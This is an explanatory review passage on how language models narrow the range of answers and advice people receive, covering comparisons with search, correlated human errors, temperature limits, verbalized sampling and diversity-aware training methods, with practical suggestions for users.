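A narrow range of answers matters less if the alternative is just as narrow. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared 27 models with Google Search on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They sent each model 200 differently worded requests on each topic, used another model to split the answers into about 70 million claims, and grouped claims that implied one another. They then adjusted for how completely each sample covered the claims its source could produce, and used entropy to calculate the effective number of claims per topic.

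Every model's answers were less varied than the top 40 search results. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, while search averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) says GPT-5 is 18.7% less varied than Google, but the correct figure is 15.7%. The real gap is probably larger, because the sampled search results covered less of search's full range than the sampled answers covered of the models' range.

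The trend was upwards over three years in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. The study covers models up to 2025, so it doesn't show whether the gap has closed since. A model can favour "oak" more strongly as a one-word answer and still include more facts in an essay about trees, so the trend doesn't necessarily conflict with Parikh's finding that later models tended to give slightly more conventional one-word answers.

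Giving models search results, known as retrieval-augmented generation, made their claims considerably more varied. The models averaged about 940 effective claims without retrieval, and retrieval added about 657. Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones, and Wright and colleagues suspect this is because they memorise more. Retrieval helped more with some countries' topics than others, perhaps because the researchers searched from the United States. The models' claims matched English Wikipedia significantly better than local-language Wikipedia for five of eight countries, and matched the local version significantly better for none.

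These figures describe what a population of users might see. Few people read 40 pages, and someone who opens only one may see fewer claims than in a single chatbot answer. False claims also count as much as true ones, so some of search's advantage may be misinformation. Still, if many people replace searching with chatbots, the range of claims they collectively see will probably shrink, unless the chatbots search too.

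### Human advisers herd too

People who share a model would seldom have judged independently without it. Those who type the same words into a search engine, for example, see much the same first page of results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites earlier work on banks that used the same risk models, so their investments looked diversified until they failed together. The paper also reports that, before ChatGPT, people's forecasting biases across five subjects closely resembled the models' (a correlation of 0.87, though from only five points), so models may have learned some of their shared errors from people.

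*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured shared errors among 6,608 human forecasters in the Good Judgment Project. Three forecasters were all wrong 2.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Hard questions account for some of this. After adjustment for difficulty and accuracy, forecasters with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training. But three members of the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were all wrong 1.21 times as often as three people from different teams. Teams may not have formed at random, so the cause is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that people who share a source of answers, such as a chatbot everyone consults, are more likely to be wrong together than people who share a way of thinking.

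A shared adviser does less harm if people's errors already overlap. In the example with 100 forecasters, advice from one model raised the group's typical error from 2.0 to 5.6 because the forecasters' errors were independent at first. If their errors instead had a correlation of 0.2, within the usual range for people, the group's error would start at 9.1 and fall to 6.9 after the advice. The advice helps the group if the initial correlation is above about 0.09. This assumes that the model's error is unrelated to people's errors, and the benefit shrinks if the model has learned the same biases.

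Common advice can also protect people from their own worst mistakes. If the forecasters' errors follow a normal distribution, about 13 of the 100 will be off by more than 30 without advice. With the model's advice, fewer than one in 200 will be off by that much on average. Even on a rare question where the model is off by 30, only about seven of the 100 would be off by more than that, because they still give their own judgement a weight of 0.45. If they copied the model, all 100 would be off by 30 on that question.

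## Whether the lost variety can be recovered

A narrow default does little harm if users can get the missing answers by asking for them. Premise 6 is that this is hard. Users can change the temperature or the prompt, and developers can change the training. When the model is used as an adviser, these changes help only if they produce different recommendations that are each sound, since random variety is easy to get but doesn't help a client.

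### Why a higher temperature does so little

One test in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* matches the question with three positions. Researchers told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to choose three options 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Over 200 requests, it chose them 98%, 2% and 1% of the time (rounded).

A model calculates its probabilities from scores called logits. If the leading option's logit is higher than the runner-up's by $\Delta$, then at temperature $T$

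$$\frac{q_{\text{leader}}}{q_{\text{runner-up}}} = e^{\Delta/T}$$

On some of the study's tasks, the gap was more than 14. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 14 makes the leader about 1.2 million times as likely as the runner-up. At 2, the highest setting OpenAI allowed, the leader is still about 1,100 times as likely. Restoring a 70% to 30% split would take a temperature near 17.

Text generated at that temperature would be gibberish. Suppose the vocabulary holds 100,000 other tokens, each with a logit 30 below that of the most likely token. At a temperature of 1, any of these tokens would appear only about once in 100 million draws. At 17, they would together take more than 99.99% of the probability. Raising the temperature works better when the collapse is milder, as in Jo's survey experiment, but choosing the best temperature for each question in that experiment required the public's answers.

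### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues, the team that measured typicality bias in raters, also proposed a way around its effects. Their method, verbalized sampling, needs only a prompt:

1. Ask for several answers in one reply, each with a probability. The standard prompt asks for five and tells the model to sample from the full distribution, or only from answers with a probability below 10%.
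2. Rescale the probabilities if they don't add up to 100%.
3. Draw one answer at random in those proportions, or keep the whole list.

Suppose a model answers A 98% of the time when asked directly. When asked for a list of answers with probabilities, it might give A 45%, B 27% and C 18%, which become 50%, 30% and 20% when rescaled to sum to 100%. A random number from 1 to 100 then determines the answer, with 1 to 50 giving A, 51 to 80 giving B and 81 to 100 giving C.

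The proposed explanation is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, so it gives one particular joke when asked for a joke about coffee, but a varied list when asked for five jokes with probabilities. The probabilities can also be informative. When the researchers asked for American states, a plain list gave every state equal weight, while the stated probabilities came much closer to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

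In creative writing, verbalized sampling raised embedding diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level from direct requests. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. The researchers also had the 70-billion-weight version of Tülu 3 continue poems. After DPO, direct requests kept 23.8% of the base model's diversity and verbalized sampling kept 66.8%. The 66.8% figure is the strongest evidence that much of the lost variety can still be recovered, though it covers one kind of writing, one family of models and one embedding measure.

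Much of the benefit comes simply from asking for a list:

| Test | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of poems, rated by people from 1 to 4 | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Variety of stories, same scale | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Variety of jokes, same scale | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Share of all valid answers found in 100 attempts | 10% | 64% | 67% |
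| Share of those attempts that were correct | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Accuracy of the top answer on hard factual questions | 31.0% | 31.3% | 32.9% |
| Harmful requests refused | 98.2% | 97.2% | 97.5% |

The probabilities helped most with poems and stories. For jokes and for questions such as "Name a US state", a list without probabilities did nearly as well. The accuracy check used 300 questions and the safety check used 353 harmful requests, and neither showed a serious decline. Listed answers were still somewhat less reliable, as about 4% were wrong, while direct answers almost never were. In the poem tests, longer lists also tended to lower quality.

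On factual questions, verbalized sampling included a correct answer among its five on 44.8% of questions, but its top answer was correct on only 32.9%. Someone who needs advice benefits from the difference only if they can recognise the right answer among the other four. Five separate direct requests did about as well, with a correct answer among them on 43.0% of questions.

Another experiment simulated people deciding how much to give to charity. Verbalized sampling roughly halved the gap between the simulated and real distributions of donations, from 0.39 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the average error for individual people only fell from 0.649 to 0.625. A model can therefore produce a more realistic mix of behaviour across a population without getting much better at predicting what any one person will do, which is closer to an adviser's job.

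For the same reason, advice should not end with a random draw from the list. A client who needs A gains nothing from a one-in-five chance of hearing C. The full list is more useful, because the client can compare the options and the reasons for them. Zhang and colleagues tested creative writing, simulated conversations, factual questions and writing mathematics problems, but not advice.

### Describing a distribution without being able to sample from it

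The GPT-4o study helps to explain why lists work. The researchers tried eight ways of getting the model's answers to follow a given distribution when it gave one answer per request, including warning it about its bias, giving it examples and telling it to follow a sampling algorithm step by step. The error (the share of answers that would have to change to match the target) stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. The algorithm failed because it needed a random number, and the numbers the model chose weren't random. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts. When the researchers ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52% of attempts.

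When they asked for the whole distribution in a single reply, the error fell to 0.03, but the prompt had already stated the distribution, so the model had to do little more than repeat it.

A second test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys and did not give the model the answers. When the model simulated 100 people one at a time, its average error was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when it was asked once to describe the public's answers. Even on the 25 questions where the descriptions were worst, their error was 0.34, against 0.49 for the simulations. So the model had kept a rough picture of public opinion that its individual answers didn't show, although it had more than a fifth of the answers in the wrong place.

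For cases that need one answer per simulated person, the researchers also found a partial remedy: varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal details in the prompt cut the error from 0.46 to 0.36. In a smaller test, changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words brought no improvement. Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave about an eighth of the improvement from the fuller changes.

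When a model gives advice, describing the range of views works better than sampling one of them, because a single reply can say how much support each view has, as Sorensen and colleagues suggested. But nobody can check the stated shares where no survey exists, and a widely supported recommendation can still be wrong.

### Which of these findings conflict

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't repair the loss on their own. If that covers every possible prompt, it conflicts with the results for verbalized sampling, where a prompt recovered much of the lost variety in Tülu 3's poems. Their experiment in which they switched off the model's reasoning doesn't conflict with those results. The conclusion still holds in a narrower sense, because prompting doesn't change the weights. Anyone who asks a plain question still gets the less varied answers.

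Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the prompt, including requests to avoid clichés, to borrow from an unexpected field and to avoid whatever most language models would write. All five reliably raised embedding diversity. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that a judging model could classify. But the share of answers it couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The rewordings also increased the variety within each model's answers more than the differences between models. The researchers did not establish whether the quality of the answers held up.

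This result is weaker than the one for lists, but the two are compatible. Rewording a request still gets one answer per conversation, and that answer can be the same each time, whereas a model writing a list can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them.

The answers to Parikh's request for "an unusual fruit" fit the same explanation. Durian made up 44% of them and rambutan 34%, so the effective number of answers by collision probability was only about three. The request replaced one typical answer with another. A manager who asks for an unconventional strategy may likewise get the same one as every rival.

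In the study of strategic advice, which is the nearest test on real advice, rewording the prompt barely changed the recommendations. But the rewordings weren't meant to draw out alternatives, so they don't show that verbalized sampling would fail. To test it well, researchers could give a model pairs of companies that need opposite strategies, ask for several options and the conditions under which each is best, and check whether the final recommendation changes with the company.

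### Rewarding variety during training

Prompts help only people who know to use them, so a change in training could reach far more users. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called MARA, which raises the reward for good answers that the reference model finds unlikely. Let $z$ be a good answer that the reference model finds likely. Every other good answer $y$ then gets the reward

$$\tilde r(y) = r(z) + \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

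The added term exactly cancels the reference model's preference, so all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. If A, B and C all score 1 and β is 0.1, MARA leaves A at 1 and raises B to 1.051 and C to 1.092. Each answer then has a probability of one third at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues report that the method improved diversity without reducing quality, in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

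An even split still gives C more weight than informed writers do. The method also equalizes the probabilities of individual texts rather than of views. In the earlier example, A has 50 wordings and B has 30, each with a probability of 1%, while C has two stock phrases at 10% each. Making all 82 texts equally likely reduces C from 20% to 2.4%. Somebody also has to decide which answers count as good. A proof checker can do that for mathematics, but a reward model would probably have to do it for advice. If that model favors familiar answers, as the raters do, it might reject C before MARA could raise C's probability.

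DARLING, which Parikh cites as a sign that diversity-aware training now exists, rewards quality and diversity together. How a reward combines the two matters for advice. Suppose a sound but common answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for diversity, and a worthless but unique one scores 0 and 1. Adding the scores gives both answers 1. Multiplying them is much safer for a client, because the sound answer gets 0.16 and the worthless one gets 0.

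Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, reward a model for covering several views in one reply. They compare the reply with a reference list of perspectives on a social situation. The largest part of the reward depends on how many of these it covers, a smaller part on whether its perspectives differ from one another, and the rest on format. If the rewards rose in proportion, a reply that covered perspectives A, B and C would earn 1.8 before the format reward, and one that left out C would earn 1.3.

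Training raised the coverage score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 21.0 to 47.2. Asking the untrained model for several perspectives raised the score only to 27.3. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 39.2 when asked for several perspectives. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the trained Qwen model on a separate benchmark of social and political questions (0.441 against 0.428), so part of Qwen's lead on the first test came from being tested on the kind of data it had trained on.

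The results depended heavily on how the rewards were weighted. Without the reward for distinct perspectives, a smaller model's replies kept getting longer during training. When that reward had the same weight as the reward for coverage, the perspectives became slightly more distinct, but coverage fell from 54.6 to 43.7 on situations with five reference perspectives.

Of the training methods here, this comes closest to what an adviser needs, because one reply sets out several defensible views without the user having to ask repeatedly. But ChatGPT drafted the perspectives, which people then reviewed. A view that ChatGPT overlooked earns no reward, so the training may pass on the narrowness it is meant to correct. The reward also gives every view equal credit, however well supported it is. Fu and colleagues measured how well replies covered the perspectives, not whether anyone made a better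 decision after reading them.

### Training on a population's answers

SFT can train a model to match a known spread of opinion. Skobelev and colleagues did this with survey answers, which lowered median collision ratios from between 1.6 and 2.9 to close to 1. The improvement also held when measured against respondents whose answers were not used in training.

An accurate version of this would be nearly enough for a pollster, but not for an adviser. A model trained on the public's answers about antibiotics for a cold would recommend antibiotics about as often as the public does, repeating the public's mistakes. Doctors' answers would be better training data, but a model that matched the spread of doctors' opinions would still give some patients the minority view at random. To learn when C is right, a model needs examples that pair each recommendation with the facts of the case. The survey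 prompts included each respondent's demographic group, so a model could in principle learn from case details with the same technique, though the experiment tested opinions rather than recommendations.

None of these training methods directly rewards a model for changing its recommendation when the client's circumstances change. Developers could build such a reward from pairs of cases that experts agree call for different advice. This reward would leave output diversity on any single case at zero, and it would target the fault that the strategy study found.

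### What a user can do now

Few of the obvious suggestions have evidence from advice itself:

| Suggestion | Closest test | Result | Tested on advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for several answers with probabilities | Creative writing, factual lists, surveys | More variety, similar accuracy | No |
| Ask for the best case for each option | Perspectives on social situations | A modest gain in coverage | No |
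| Reword the question | Metaphors, surveys, business strategy | More variety in the first two, little change in strategy | Yes, with little effect |
| Change a fact and ask again | Business strategy, climate policy | Exposed recommendations that ignored relevant facts or followed irrelevant ones | Yes, as a check |
| Present the model's answer as your own idea | Multiple-choice questions | Lower stated confidence | No |
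| Ask another company's model | Test questions, one-word answers | Many of the same errors and favourites | Only for strategy, where models mostly agreed |
| Consult a person | One-word answers, judging sentences | More varied answers, less similar errors | No |

Asking for the best case for each option is probably the most useful habit, even without a direct test. It doesn't depend on which option the model favours, and it gives the user arguments to check. It helps if the user names the options where possible, because a model left to choose them may omit C. It also helps to ask what would have to be true for each option to be best, because this ties the model's advice to facts that the user knows and can correct.

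The best way to check whether a recommendation depends on the facts a user gives is to change one of them and ask again. A shop owner could describe the same shop in two separate conversations, saying in one that customers care mainly about quality and in the other that they care mainly about price. If the advice is the same both times, the model is probably not using that information. On a policy question, the user can ask once as if the policy were new and once as if it already existed. Neither check shows which recommendation is right.

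Consulting several assistants adds less than it seems to. Parikh compares asking three of them to drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution. A person is more likely to bring a different view, and may know things about the user's situation that the prompt left out. It is better to ask that person before showing them the model's answer, since people who have seen the same forecast tend to share its errors.
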